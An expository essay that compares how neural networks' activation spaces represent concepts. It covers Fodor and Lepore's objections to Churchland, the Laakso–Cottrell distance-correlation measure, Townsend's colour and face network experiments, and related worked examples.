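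Suppose two neighbours have spaces with the same two axes, size and friendliness, each running from 0 to 1. One grew up with dogs and puts DOG at (0.5, 0.8). The other was once bitten by a dog and puts DOG at (0.5, 0.2). We would ordinarily say that they have the same concept and disagree about how friendly dogs are. But two people can also use one word for different concepts, as when an American and a Briton talk about "football", and then their points would differ too. We can't tell from the coordinates alone whether the neighbours' difference of 0.6 on the friendliness axis is a difference of concept or of belief.

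Beliefs can also change the number of dimensions. In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. On their reading, the first person's space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara and the second person's doesn't. Churchland's theory, as they understood it, defines likeness of content only within one set of dimensions, which would have the odd consequence that the two people couldn't both think about Nebraska. The same problem arises with a vet, who knows far more about dogs than most people and so presumably locates DOG on far more dimensions.

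People can also weight the same dimensions differently. Two people might agree that literacy matters in judging both philosophers and engineers, but one thinks it matters mostly for philosophers and the other mostly for engineers. Fodor and Lepore saw no principled way to say how far apart this makes the two people's concepts.

Fodor and Lepore acknowledged that this problem isn't specific to geometry. Any theory that ties content to belief has to separate the beliefs that matter to content from those that don't, and they doubted that anyone could do so without an analytic–synthetic distinction. They objected that Churchland had presented his theory as progress on this very problem. We can still ask how badly the problem affects each version of the theory.

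On the region reading, the two neighbours have the same concept if each has a region into which dogs and only dogs fall, because they then sort animals in the same way. Their DOG prototypes can still lie in different places, and their different views about friendliness are collateral. This works only as long as they agree about cases. If one neighbour sees a wolf in the distance and calls it a dog, his activation vector falls in his dog region, and nothing in the space shows whether he has made a mistake or has a broader concept that includes wolves. To call it a mistake, we need a standard outside the space, such as what his training was meant to achieve or which animals the concept is really about.

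On the relative-position reading, the neighbours have slightly different concepts, because DOG is closer to WOLF for one than for the other. A holist can accept this. According to Block, some holists deny any real difference between changing one's meanings and changing one's beliefs. This position is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary idea that people can share a concept and disagree about the thing it represents. Calvo Garzón later used the collateral information problem against the experiments that Churchland took to have answered Fodor and Lepore.

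### Vectors for words

Language models have since made spaces of meaning much more familiar. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, ask whether Fodor and Lepore's objections apply to them. These models derive a vector for each word from the company it keeps in a large body of text. In the simplest kind, each axis counts how often the word occurs near some other word. Grindrod and colleagues give this invented example:

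| | Near "paws" | Near "bark" | Near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each axis stands for a fact about how people use words, such as how often "dog" occurs near "bark", rather than a semantic property like being furry or blue. In a model built with a neural network, the axes usually lack even this kind of clear interpretation. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that, because none of the axes is a semantic property, such models need no principled line between the semantic properties that serve as axes and those that the space represents. This is close to what Churchland said about hidden units in 1993, with the advantage that these models plainly work for many purposes.

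Grindrod and colleagues accept that part of the objection remains. Two words might be close together in a space with a certain number of dimensions and far apart in a space with one more, and it isn't obvious which result to believe. They treat the number of dimensions as a setting to choose by testing how well the resulting model performs. This seems reasonable for an engineer who wants a useful model, but it is less satisfying as an account of what makes two words similar in meaning, since the answer might depend on which tasks we use to judge performance.

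Their example also shows that fixing the axes does not fix similarity. By straight-line distance, "cat" is closer to "bird" (about 66) than to "dog" (about 73), mainly because "dog" occurs so often near "bark". Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, puts "cat" closer to "dog", as one would expect, with about 0.61 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". Researchers have good practical reasons to prefer cosine similarity for word counts, but Fodor and Lepore's point that things are similar only in some respect applies to the choice of measure as well as the choice of axes.

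Grindrod and colleagues drop the requirement of a common space when comparing models. They identify a word's meaning mainly with its relations to nearby words. If a word has the same hundred nearest neighbours in two models, that is a reason to think both represent it similarly, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. Rotating all the vectors together changes every coordinate but doesn't change which words are nearest to each other.

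This also gives them a way to test how unstable a holistic system is. They built one model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words), then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words to see how the neighbours changed. They built another from Wikipedia and a philosophy encyclopedia. They found that a word's resistance to change was roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently the text used it. New text altered the relations between words without disrupting the whole system.

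That is useful evidence against the strongest fears about holism. Each meaning in a system can depend on many others and still change only a little when the system learns something new. The evidence is less direct on whether two people can share a meaning, because adding a short story to a long novel is more like one person learning a little than like two people with separate histories. Grindrod and colleagues also leave open whether patterns of word use determine meaning.

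Comparing lists of neighbours is easy here because both models label their points with the same English words. The points in the hidden layers of two image-recognition networks have no such labels, but one can give both networks the same pictures and record which point each picture produces. Churchland took this approach in 1998, when he gave up matching dimensions and adopted Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of the distances between points.

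## Sameness of distances between points

In his 1998 proposal, as Townsend describes it, Churchland imagined joining a network's prototypes with straight lines to form a solid with the prototypes at its corners. Two networks represent their categories in the same way if their solids have the same shape, regardless of where the solids lie in their activation spaces, which way they are turned, or what any axis stands for.

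Churchland's example was a pair of imaginary networks that sort photographs of faces into four families: the Hatfields, the McCoys, the Wilsons and the Andersons. In each network, the six lines joining the four family prototypes form a tetrahedron. If the Hatfield prototype is nearer to the McCoy prototype than to the Anderson prototype in one network, the same has to be true in the other for the shapes to match. Four points never need more than three dimensions, so the prototypes in a network with 80 hidden units would still form an ordinary tetrahedron in its 80-dimensional space. With more categories, the prototypes may form a solid with too many dimensions to draw, which he called a hypersolid.

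To measure how nearly two solids match, he compared their corresponding edges:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

Here AB is the distance between prototypes A and B in one network, A′B′ is the distance between the corresponding prototypes in the other, and the average is over all the edges. Suppose the Hatfield and McCoy prototypes are 0.6 apart in one network and 0.4 apart in the other. That edge contributes 0.2/1.0, or 0.2. If the other five edges match exactly, the average is about 0.03 and the similarity about 0.97. Because the formula divides by the sum of the two lengths, an edge's contribution depends only on their ratio, so lengths of 0.06 and 0.04 would also contribute 0.2.

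Churchland did not apply this formula to trained networks. His evidence came from Laakso and Cottrell, who had used their own measure on networks that categorise colours and mostly found high similarity.

### The Laakso–Cottrell measure

Laakso and Cottrell compare all the points that a set of stimuli produces, where Churchland's formula compares only the prototypes. Their procedure has four steps:

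1. Give both networks the same m stimuli and record the hidden layer's activation vector for each stimulus.
2. In each network separately, calculate the Euclidean distance between every pair of vectors. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network.
3. Write the two lists of distances in the same order, so that the distance between stimuli 1 and 2 in one network stands beside the distance between stimuli 1 and 2 in the other.
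4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the lists.

Four stimuli give six distances. The 627 colour samples in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments give 196,251.

If d is a distance in one network, e is the matching distance in the other, and d̄ and ē are the averages of the two lists, the correlation is

r = Σ(d − d̄)(e − ē) / √(Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²)

The result is high when pairs of stimuli that are unusually far apart in one network are also unusually far apart in the other. The measure doesn't use distances between a vector from one network and a vector from the other, which made no sense for networks with three and five hidden units. For the three fruit-and-hammer networks described earlier, the measure is 1 for A and B, whose distances are the same, and −0.16 for A and C, because the apple's near and far neighbours in A are reversed in C.

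Before this, researchers usually compared hidden layers with cluster diagrams. A clustering program joins the two closest activation vectors, then the next closest vectors or groups, until everything belongs to one tree. Researchers could then make a tree for each network and check whether the same stimuli ended up on the same branches. Laakso and Cottrell thought the method was adequate for judging similarity by eye, but it doesn't give a number, and they knew of no accepted and rigorous way to compare two trees.

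Trees have other drawbacks. Swapping the two branches at any fork doesn't change the tree, so two drawings of the same tree may look quite different. A tree of m points also has only m − 1 joins, far fewer than the number of distances, so it must leave out much of the detail. Some methods for comparing trees did exist, including one that Robert Sokal and James Rohlf proposed in 1962 for the classification of organisms. It too correlates two lists of pairwise numbers, the heights at which each pair's branches join in each tree. Laakso and Cottrell's measure applies the same kind of correlation directly to the distances.

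### Changes that leave the measure the same

An invariance of a measure is a change to a representation that does not affect the measure's value. Laakso and Cottrell list translation, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

Translation shifts every point by the same amount in the same direction. Distances depend only on the differences between activations, so they don't change if every activation of a unit rises by 0.1. Rotation and reflection also preserve distances, just as turning a photograph or viewing it in a mirror doesn't change how far apart the people in it are.

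These invariances cover the 48 equivalent versions of the eight-input network. Exchanging two hidden units reflects the activation space, and reversing a unit reflects and then shifts it, so all the versions have the same distances between points. The measure correctly gives 1 for any two of them. Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), likewise counted a mirror image as an equivalent conceptual framework, even though a left hand cannot be rotated to match a right one.

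Uniform scaling multiplies every distance in a network by the same number. The correlation r does not change, because that number appears once in the numerator of its formula and once in the denominator, and cancels.

The number of hidden units doesn't have to match either. The length of each list depends on the number of stimuli, so a layer of three units and a layer of three hundred give equally long lists for the same stimuli. Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem when they compare a model's units with recordings from single cells or with brain scans. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) adopted a similar solution.

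### A worked example

Suppose network X has two hidden units and network Y has three. Both receive the same four stimuli, A to D, and respond as follows:

| Stimulus | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) |
| B | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |
| C | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) |
| D | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.9, 0.6) |

The coordinates have little in common, and Y's first unit gives the same response to everything. The distances are these:

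| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A–C | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A–D | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| B–C | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| B–D | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C–D | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Every distance in Y is half the corresponding distance in X (the small discrepancies come from rounding), so the correlation is exactly 1. Churchland's formula gives a lower score. An edge of length d in X has length d/2 in Y, so the difference is d/2 and the sum is 3d/2. Every edge therefore contributes 1/3, and the similarity is 2/3.

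The two measures give different results here only because X and Y differ in scale. Churchland also suggested a version of his formula that corrects for this by multiplying each length in the second network by a factor c, the total length of the edges in the first network divided by the total in the second. For X and Y, c is 2, so the corrected lengths match and the similarity rises to 1.

Duplicating a network's hidden units shows why this correction is reasonable. Suppose we give every hidden unit of X a twin with the same incoming weights, and divide each unit's outgoing weights equally between the twins. The later layers receive the same total input, so the network behaves exactly as before. But every distance in the hidden layer is now √2 times as long, and Churchland's uncorrected formula gives the network and its enlarged copy a similarity of only 0.83. That seems wrong, at least if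 the aim is to compare how the two networks represent things and not how many units they use.

Scale could still matter in a brain, where neurons are noisy. If random variation moves each point by about 0.05, a system whose points are 0.5 apart will rarely confuse them, while a system with the same shape at a tenth of the size will often confuse them. The correlation between the two systems' distances would still be 1, because their shapes match, even though the smaller system is much worse at telling its points apart.

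A correlation of 1 doesn't guarantee the same shape. It requires only that the pairs of distances lie on a rising straight line, which need not pass through zero. For example, adding 0.1 to each side of a triangle with sides 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gives a triangle with sides 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The correlation between the two sets of lengths is 1, but only the first triangle has a right angle. Churchland's corrected formula distinguishes the two, but only barely, with a score of 0.98.

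### Townsend's comparison

The worked example might suggest that the two measures agree once we correct for scale. Townsend tried both on four sets of 105 trained networks and found that they can diverge much further. They gave consistent results for his colour networks but not for the face networks described earlier. These are the results for one set of those, trained on 11 pictures each of 15 people:

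| Points compared | Laakso–Cottrell measure | Churchland's formula |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| One prototype per person | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pictures of the same person | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The two measures use different scales, since a correlation can be negative and Churchland's formula never gives a value below 0. Unrelated distances usually have a correlation near 0, but two lists of random lengths between 0 and 1 would score about 0.61 on his formula. The 0.53 in the last row is therefore a low score, and Townsend reads it as consistent with the weak correlation beside it. The difference in scale can't reconcile the scores for the prototypes, where the networks look almost identical on Churchland's formula but almost unrelated on the Laakso–Cottrell measure.

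For example, suppose the distances between three prototypes are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one network and, for the same pairs, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 in another. The closest pair in one network is the most distant pair in the other, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is −1. Churchland's formula still gives a similarity of 0.93, because the two distances for each pair of prototypes differ little relative to their sum. Correcting for scale changes nothing, since both sets of distances add up to 3.

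Townsend gives a similar example with four points, where A is closest to D in one arrangement and furthest from D in the other. The correlation between the two arrangements is −0.48, while Churchland's formula gives 0.69, which could easily be mistaken for moderate similarity. Townsend prefers the Laakso–Cottrell measure because it is more sensitive to which pairs are close and which are far apart.

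For the relative-position reading, on which it matters whether apples are more like pears or hammers, this preference seems right. But when all the distances are nearly equal, the correlation depends entirely on small differences, which may be accidents of training. This could well have happened with the face prototypes. Each person had a separate output unit, and nothing in the task made one person more like another, so a network could place them all about equally far apart. Two such networks would have nearly the same relative distances between faces, but their correlation could still be close to zero. The 0.07 is good evidence that the networks share no detailed ordering of the faces, but weaker evidence that they represent the faces differently. Reporting the spread of the distances alongside the correlation would help.

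### The premise that the reply denies

Laakso and Cottrell agree with Fodor and Lepore that, in state-space semantics, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the others in its space. But they think it is possible to determine whether two spaces contain the same or similar relations.

Laakso and Cottrell reply to the argument from dimensions by replacing premise 1, which ties similarity of content to similar positions in the same space. They hold instead that points in two different spaces represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distance relations. Premises 2 and 3 can then be true without undermining their account, since the distances are computed from the activation values alone, without matching units between the networks.

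Measuring how similar two networks' distance structures are does not settle the whole dispute, because Fodor and Lepore were asking what sameness of content is. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, notes that this is not a question about what anyone can measure, though Churchland, like Laakso and Cottrell, sometimes writes as if it were. To infer likeness of content from the measure, one must also accept that distance structure fixes content, and Fodor and Lepore did not. They called Churchland's reply an "egregious ignoratio elenchi", a glaring case of missing the point.

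The measure also gives one number for two whole spaces, whereas people usually want to know whether two thinkers share a particular concept. Two networks might have an overall correlation of 0.9 and still place the dog point very differently relative to the others. One could correlate only the distances from the dog point to each of the other points, and Churchland holds that we can define when two individual prototypes have matching positions in their respective families.

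### Labels, distances and pairs

The procedure assumes that we know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell state this assumption and label each point with the stimulus that produced it. The result depends heavily on these labels. If we swap only the labels A and D in network Y, its correlation with X falls from 1 to −0.25, although the shape formed by Y's points hasn't changed. Churchland later conceded that his own formula also needs such a pairing, but he argued that the pairing need not come from the stimuli.

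It also assumes that Euclidean distance is the right distance, and so treats a difference of 0.1 in one unit as equal to a difference of 0.1 in any other, even if the next layer relies heavily on one and hardly on the other. Giving every unit of X a twin left the correlation at 1. If we give a twin only to the first unit, again dividing its outgoing weights, the network still behaves exactly as before, but its correlation with the original X drops to 0.96. With a hundred copies of that unit, it drops to about 0.74. Two networks that do the same thing in arguably the same way can therefore get a mediocre score because one has more units for some distinctions than for others. Brains could easily differ in this way too.

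All pairs of stimuli count equally, so the choice of stimuli affects the result. Suppose we compare two networks using ten pictures of apples, ten of pears and eighty of hammers. Of the 4,950 pairs, 3,160 consist of two hammers and only 100 consist of an apple and a pear. The score will hardly depend on how the networks relate apples to pears, even if that was what we wanted to know.

Churchland thought that including every point would give a finer-grained comparison than using the prototypes alone. But including them all may also hide a difference between networks. In Townsend's face networks, the correlation between distances was high across all the pictures but close to zero across the prototypes. A network that recognises people well tends to put pictures of the same person closer together than pictures of different people. This contrast alone can produce a high correlation between two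 networks that identify the people in the pictures in the same way, even if they have nothing else in common.

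## The colour-network experiments and later tests of them

Laakso and Cottrell tested their measure on networks that learned to name colours. They wanted to know whether networks given the same colours in different forms would arrive at similar distances between their hidden-layer points, and whether the number of hidden units would matter. They thought of each form of input as the sensory system of a different "species". Networks with the same form of input but different numbers of hidden units were like members of one species with different numbers of neurons.

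### Four encodings of the same colours

The colours came from a Finnish database of spectrophotometer readings, which record how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. Each sample had 61 readings, taken every 5 nanometres from 400 (violet) to 700 (red). Laakso and Cottrell used the 627 samples classed as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. For their first experiment they kept 12 evenly spaced readings per sample and encoded the samples in four ways:

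| Encoding | Input units | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Each reading as a number between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | Each reading as an eight-digit binary number, with one unit per digit |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The three digits of the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627 |

The sequential encoding contains no information about light. A network could still learn from it because the list was mostly in order of colour, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows, so samples with nearby numbers were usually the same colour. But consecutive samples sometimes have encodings that are far apart. Sample 459 becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) and sample 460 becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0), a distance of about 0.9, while samples 458 and 459 are only 0.1 apart. The end of the list also seems to have run through the colours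 a second time, since Laakso and Cottrell's cluster diagrams label sample 540 red, 560 yellow, 580 green, 600 blue and 620 purple.

Each network had three hidden units and five output units, one per colour. For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random weights. They trained each network on 523 samples for up to 10,000 cycles and used the other 104 to decide when to stop. They then recorded the hidden layer's response to all 627 samples.

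The hidden layers of networks with the same encoding correlated at more than 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were all above 0.8 for the real, binary and gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower when one of the networks was sequential. Cluster diagrams of the hidden layers grouped the colours much as people would, but diagrams of the inputs mixed the greens with other colours. Laakso and Cottrell published a longer journal version in 2000. Townsend reports that it gives correlations above 0.9 within an encoding, and that the sequential networks are again the exception to the agreement between encodings.

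### Hidden layers of different sizes

In the second experiment Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. They used only the real encoding, now with all 61 readings, and a variation on the sequential one. The networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The rest gave these average correlations:

| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
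| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units, with each other | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Ten networks with 5 hidden units, with each other | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Hidden layers (3 to 10 units) with their own inputs | 0.232 | 0.333 |

The last row shows that the hidden layers did not resemble each other merely because they had copied the distances between the inputs. If they had, they would also have resembled the inputs. The networks had evidently rearranged the colours in much the same way whether they had three hidden units or ten.

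Laakso and Cottrell concluded that two individuals may represent the world alike even if their senses and their numbers of neurons differ. They called their measure "a robust criterion of content similarity" and saw some hope that people could communicate even if state-space semantics is true. The evidence is good for the claim about numbers of neurons, at least over the small range of units tested. Townsend repeated all the experiments and obtained similar results.

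He also found that two hidden units were enough to sort the same five colours in networks he trained for another purpose. The two-unit networks in 1998 therefore probably failed because of how they were trained. Two units can be enough because a straight line can separate each colour from the other four if the five form a ring in the plane.

### How much the species differed

The conclusion about sensory organs is weaker. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to have little in common, and checked this by applying their measure to the input patterns. The real and gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6.

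The real and gaussian encodings match because similar readings produce similar bumps in the gaussian encoding, so samples that are close together in one encoding are close together in the other. The binary encoding changes the distances more. The readings 127 and 128 are almost equal, but they become 01111111 and 10000000, which differ in every digit, while 0 and 128 differ in only one. Agreement between the real and gaussian networks is therefore hardly more impressive than agreement between two networks with the same encoding. The binary networks are a better test because their agreement with the others rose from about 0.6 at the input to more than 0.8 at the hidden layer.

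Only the sequential encoding was very different, with distances almost uncorrelated with those in the other three. In the second experiment, the hidden layers of the sequential networks correlated with those of the real networks at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained the networks less than in the first experiment. This time they trained each network for at least 500 cycles, then stopped once 50 cycles had passed without improvement on the held-out samples.

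This may be right, since the longer training in the first experiment did go with higher agreement. But Laakso and Cottrell also changed the number of readings, the sequential encoding and the order of the samples, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of training time. The shorter training was also enough for the sequential networks to agree with one another at 0.934. The 1998 paper contains no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how many colours each kind of network named correctly. This matters because Laakso and Cottrell had asked whether species that divide up the world in the same way also represent it in the same way. If the sequential networks named many samples wrongly, they were not dividing it up in the same way.

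### The effect of shared labels

All the networks learned to group colours under the same five names, and this shared grouping alone can raise the correlation between them, as it can for the face networks described earlier.

Suppose that, in each of two networks, all the samples of a colour produce the same point, and the five points form a regular pentagon. Going round the pentagon, the first network has red, yellow, green, blue and purple, while the second has red, green, purple, yellow and blue. Colours that are neighbours in one network are never neighbours in the other, so the distances between the five points in one network have a correlation of −1 with those in the other. But with equal numbers of samples of each colour, the correlation over all pairs of samples is about 0.56, because about a fifth of the pairs consist of two samples of the same colour, whose distance is zero in both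 networks. If the colours in the second network are in a random order, the correlation over all pairs of samples averages about 0.78.

With four or more hidden units, a network could also place all five colours equally far apart. Two such networks would have a correlation of 1 just because they sort the samples into the same groups. Trained networks spread out the samples of each colour, which lowers these correlations. Still, a correlation of 0.8 between two species could come largely from their shared labels.

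On the region reading of content, two networks need to sort the samples in the same way, and the measure appropriately gives them a higher score when they do. But whether red is closer to purple or to green matters on the relative-position reading, and the correlation over all samples is a poor guide to that.

The sequential networks' correlation of 0.3 with the real networks is lower than even the correlation between the two opposed pentagons. So in at least one of the two sets, the networks had probably not gathered the colours into tight groups. This gives some support to Laakso and Cottrell's explanation that the networks needed more training.

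One way to find out what the labels contribute is to measure the hidden layer of a network trained without them. *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* describes such a baseline for networks that learned to categorise lines. Before learning any categories, separate networks learned only to reproduce eight lines in each of six encodings, and the distances between their hidden activation vectors showed how they arranged the lines. The same could be done for colours. Laakso and Cottrell's comparison with the raw inputs is also a useful baseline, but it doesn't show how similar the hidden layers would have become without colour names.

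### Townsend's face networks

Townsend separates the effect of grouping from other similarities by comparing all points, then only the prototypes, then the points within each category. Comparing only the prototypes leaves out all pairs within a category, so shared grouping can't inflate the result.

His face networks with 5 to 25 hidden units came in two sets of 105. One set learned from the Yale collection of fifteen people, and the other from a collection called CAFE, which has eight pictures each of ten people with different expressions. For each collection he also trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units. The networks identified between 91 and 99 percent of the pictures he had kept back for testing. The average correlations were these:

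| Points compared | CAFE, 5–25 units | Yale, 5–25 units | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| One prototype per person | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Pictures of the same person | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

In the smaller networks, shared grouping must account for nearly all of each correlation (0.83 and 0.74). Laakso and Cottrell reported similar correlations between their species, so a correlation of about 0.8 is not by itself good evidence that two networks relate their categories in the same way.

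The larger networks agreed much more closely about which people were alike, although nothing in their training required it. Townsend attributes this to their having enough hidden units. But some of the difference could arise because all the larger networks were the same size, while most comparisons among the smaller ones were between networks of different sizes.

The larger networks may also have started out more alike. When a layer has many units with random weights, the distances between its activation vectors tend to follow the distances between the inputs, because the distortions from individual units partly average out. They average out less in a layer of five or ten units, so each small network starts with a more idiosyncratic arrangement. If so, some of the similarity between the 80-unit networks comes from preserving the distances between the original pictures, not from learning the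 same thing about faces. One could check this by comparing their hidden layers with the distances between the pictures and with the hidden layers of untrained networks.

### Townsend's colour networks

Townsend then returned to Laakso and Cottrell's 627 colour samples. They were chips from the Munsell system, which classifies colours by hue, value (lightness) and chroma (saturation). He trained one group of networks to name the five hues, a second to sort the same samples into eight levels of value, and a third to sort them into seven levels of chroma. He trained 345 networks in all, with hidden layers of up to 25 units. The hue networks got more than 99 percent of their test samples right, the value networks about 98 percent and the chroma networks about 81 percent.

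| Average correlation | Hue | Value | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with hidden layer, all samples | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Inputs with hidden layer, prototypes | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Hidden layers with each other, all samples | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Hidden layers with each other, prototypes | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Hidden layers with each other, within categories | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

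The fourth row supports Laakso and Cottrell's conclusion better than their own figures do. Grouping the samples by hue in the same way can't produce the value of 0.92 between the prototypes of different hue networks, so these networks must also place the same hues close together.

Part of this agreement was already present in the inputs. When Townsend averaged the input patterns for each hue, the distances between these averages correlated at 0.76 with the distances between the hidden-layer prototypes. But two sets of distances that each correlate at 0.76 with a third would correlate with each other at only about 0.58 if they had nothing else in common. The hue networks must therefore have changed the arrangement of the hues in similar ways. Five hues give only ten distances, which is not many for a correlation, but the result held up when Townsend trained networks on a second set of Munsell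 samples with ten hues, which give 45 distances. The average correlation between prototypes was 0.97.

The correlations within categories are lower, but they are interesting because the labels don't specify how a network should arrange one red relative to another. The average of 0.66 for hue is also well above the roughly 0.29 expected if the networks had only inherited the arrangement from their inputs, with which they correlated at 0.54. The networks preserved or created some order among the reds that the task didn't require. Townsend calls such information unexploited content, since another system could extract it but the network doesn't use it to name the hue.

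He also compared networks that had learned different tasks from the same 627 samples. The average correlation was 0.17 between hue and value networks, 0.33 between value and chroma networks, and 0.57 between hue and chroma networks. On the second set of samples, the averages were 0.07, 0.37 and 0.40. Training two networks on the same samples is therefore not enough to give them similar hidden layers, and the task they learn matters at least as much. This is to be expected if labels strongly affect distances. It also means that the high correlations in the 1998 experiments depended on giving all the networks the same task.

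Townsend's last comparison was with the Munsell system itself. He spaced the hues equally around a circle, in colour-wheel order, and correlated the distances between them with the distances between the networks' prototypes. The correlation was 0.89 for five hues and 0.97 for ten. For value and chroma, which he treated as positions along a line, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97. Each hue had its own output unit, so the output coding did not indicate that yellow lies between red and green. Townsend takes the correlations to support the view that the structure of a network's representations resembles the structure of what they represent.

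Some of that resemblance presumably comes from the spectra. This is almost inevitable for value, since a lighter surface reflects more light overall and so produces higher input activations. The resemblance for hue is more impressive, because the hue networks had rearranged their inputs the most.

### Networks with different histories

All the networks in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments learned from the same samples, presented in four encodings that were analogous to different senses. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argued that the experiments therefore can't answer Fodor and Lepore's problem about collateral information, the idiosyncratic beliefs that each person has about dogs or anything else. People acquire different beliefs because they encounter different things.

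Calvo Garzón had worked out an earlier form of the objection in his 1999 thesis, using the example of a network that learns to add two numbers. Each number can be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, so there are 36 possible pairs. A network can learn the whole task from five pairs if their sums are well spread out between 0 and 1. He calls a training set like this "inductively robust". An "inductively weak" set is less representative, so the network needs more examples to learn the same rule. His example of a weak set has fourteen pairs, twelve of which have sums between 0.2 and 0.4.

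Calvo Garzón expected two networks with robust but different training sets to have highly correlated hidden layers. If one network had robust training and the other weak training, he expected the correlation to be low, even if both added correctly. A dog breeder has had something like the robust training, and a person who has met only a few dogs has had something like the weak training. Both can tell dogs from other animals, and we would ordinarily say that they share the concept of a dog. If he was right about the networks, state-space semantics would imply that their concepts differ.

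He didn't train the networks to find out. According to the thesis, Laakso, Cottrell and Churchland acknowledged privately that their published replies had not dealt with the problem. Cottrell added that the simulations were never meant to address it and shouldn't be expected to.

The objection is right about what the experiments covered, but the prediction is less certain. Two networks that perform a task equally well may have similar hidden layers, like Townsend's hue networks, or dissimilar ones, like his smaller face networks. The addition example doesn't show which would happen. If both networks add correctly, their hidden layers must preserve enough information to recover the sum, and that might make the distances similar despite the difference in training.

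On Townsend's reading, Calvo Garzón also objects that the measure applies only to networks with identical inputs and tasks, which people never have. Townsend's answer is to compare prototypes. Two networks that learned about dogs from entirely different pictures each have an average point for dogs, and we can compare its distances from the average points for cats and wolves across the two networks. A simpler answer is that the measure requires both networks to respond to the same stimuli during the comparison, but not to have learned from the same stimuli. We could show the breeder and the other person the same fifty photographs, which neither had seen before.

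Townsend's second set of colour samples provides a partial test. It had 1,269 samples in ten hues, with 421 readings per sample. He compared networks trained on it with networks trained on the original 627 samples, using the samples common to both sets. For the hue networks, the average correlation was 0.90 over all these samples, 0.90 between the prototypes of the five shared hues, and 0.65 within hues. The networks had therefore arranged the shared colours similarly despite differences in the number of examples, the detail of the readings and the number of hues they had to name.

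But these training histories were not very different. The larger set contained a counterpart of every sample in the smaller one, and both covered the same range of lightness and saturation. In Calvo Garzón's terms, both were probably robust. A harder test would train one network mainly on pale reds and another mainly on dark ones, with just enough other samples for both to learn the hues, and then give both the same new colours. If their arrangements differed, the correlation would show by how much, but not whether the networks had different concepts of red or the same concept and different information about red things.

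## Matching two spaces without labels

All these comparisons used labels to pair the points of one network with those of another. In 1999, the philosopher Evan Tiffany objected that this looked like cheating. A label records what caused an activation vector, but Churchland wanted similarity of content to depend only on relations inside each network. Churchland replied in *Neurosemantics*, a chapter of his 2007 book, that the labels are unnecessary because two matching solids nearly always fit together in only one way.

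Suppose, for instance, that we copy the four points of network X from the earlier worked example and swap the labels B and D in the copy. The shape doesn't change, but the correlation between X and the copy falls from 1 to about −0.70, mainly because the measure now compares the shortest distance in one with the longest in the other. If we ignore the labels and try all 24 ways of pairing the original points with the copied ones, only the pairing that undoes the swap gives a correlation of 1.

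The second-best pairing swaps A and B and still gives about 0.96, because A and B are close together and so have similar distances to C and D. A little noise in the copy could make this pairing rank first.

Churchland described the search using two tetrahedra of the same shape. He would lay the longest edge of one along the longest edge of the other, in the direction that lines up the remaining corners, and then turn one solid around the shared edge until all the corners meet. He would also try the mirror image of one solid. Real networks never match perfectly, so for them he would find the position with the smallest total distance between corners before calculating the similarity.

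He suggested that two frameworks are close to incommensurable, or impossible to translate into each other, if their best fit scores no more than about 0.5. This threshold seems too low, because unrelated lists of distances score about 0.61 on his formula. Choosing the best of many pairings raises the score further, and it raises the correlation too. A high score after a search is therefore weak evidence that two structures match, unless we know how high unrelated structures would score after the same search. A better test is to hide known labels, search for the pairing, and count how many points it matches correctly.

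### Symmetrical shapes

The search cannot find a unique answer if the shape is symmetrical. A square matches itself in eight ways, through four rotations (counting the one that leaves it where it is) and four reflections. If four prototypes lie at the corners of a square, eight of the 24 pairings give a correlation of 1 and the other sixteen give −0.5. We cannot choose among the eight from the distances alone, but a little outside information would help. If we know the partner of one corner, only two pairings are left, and if we also know the partner of a corner next to it, only one is left.

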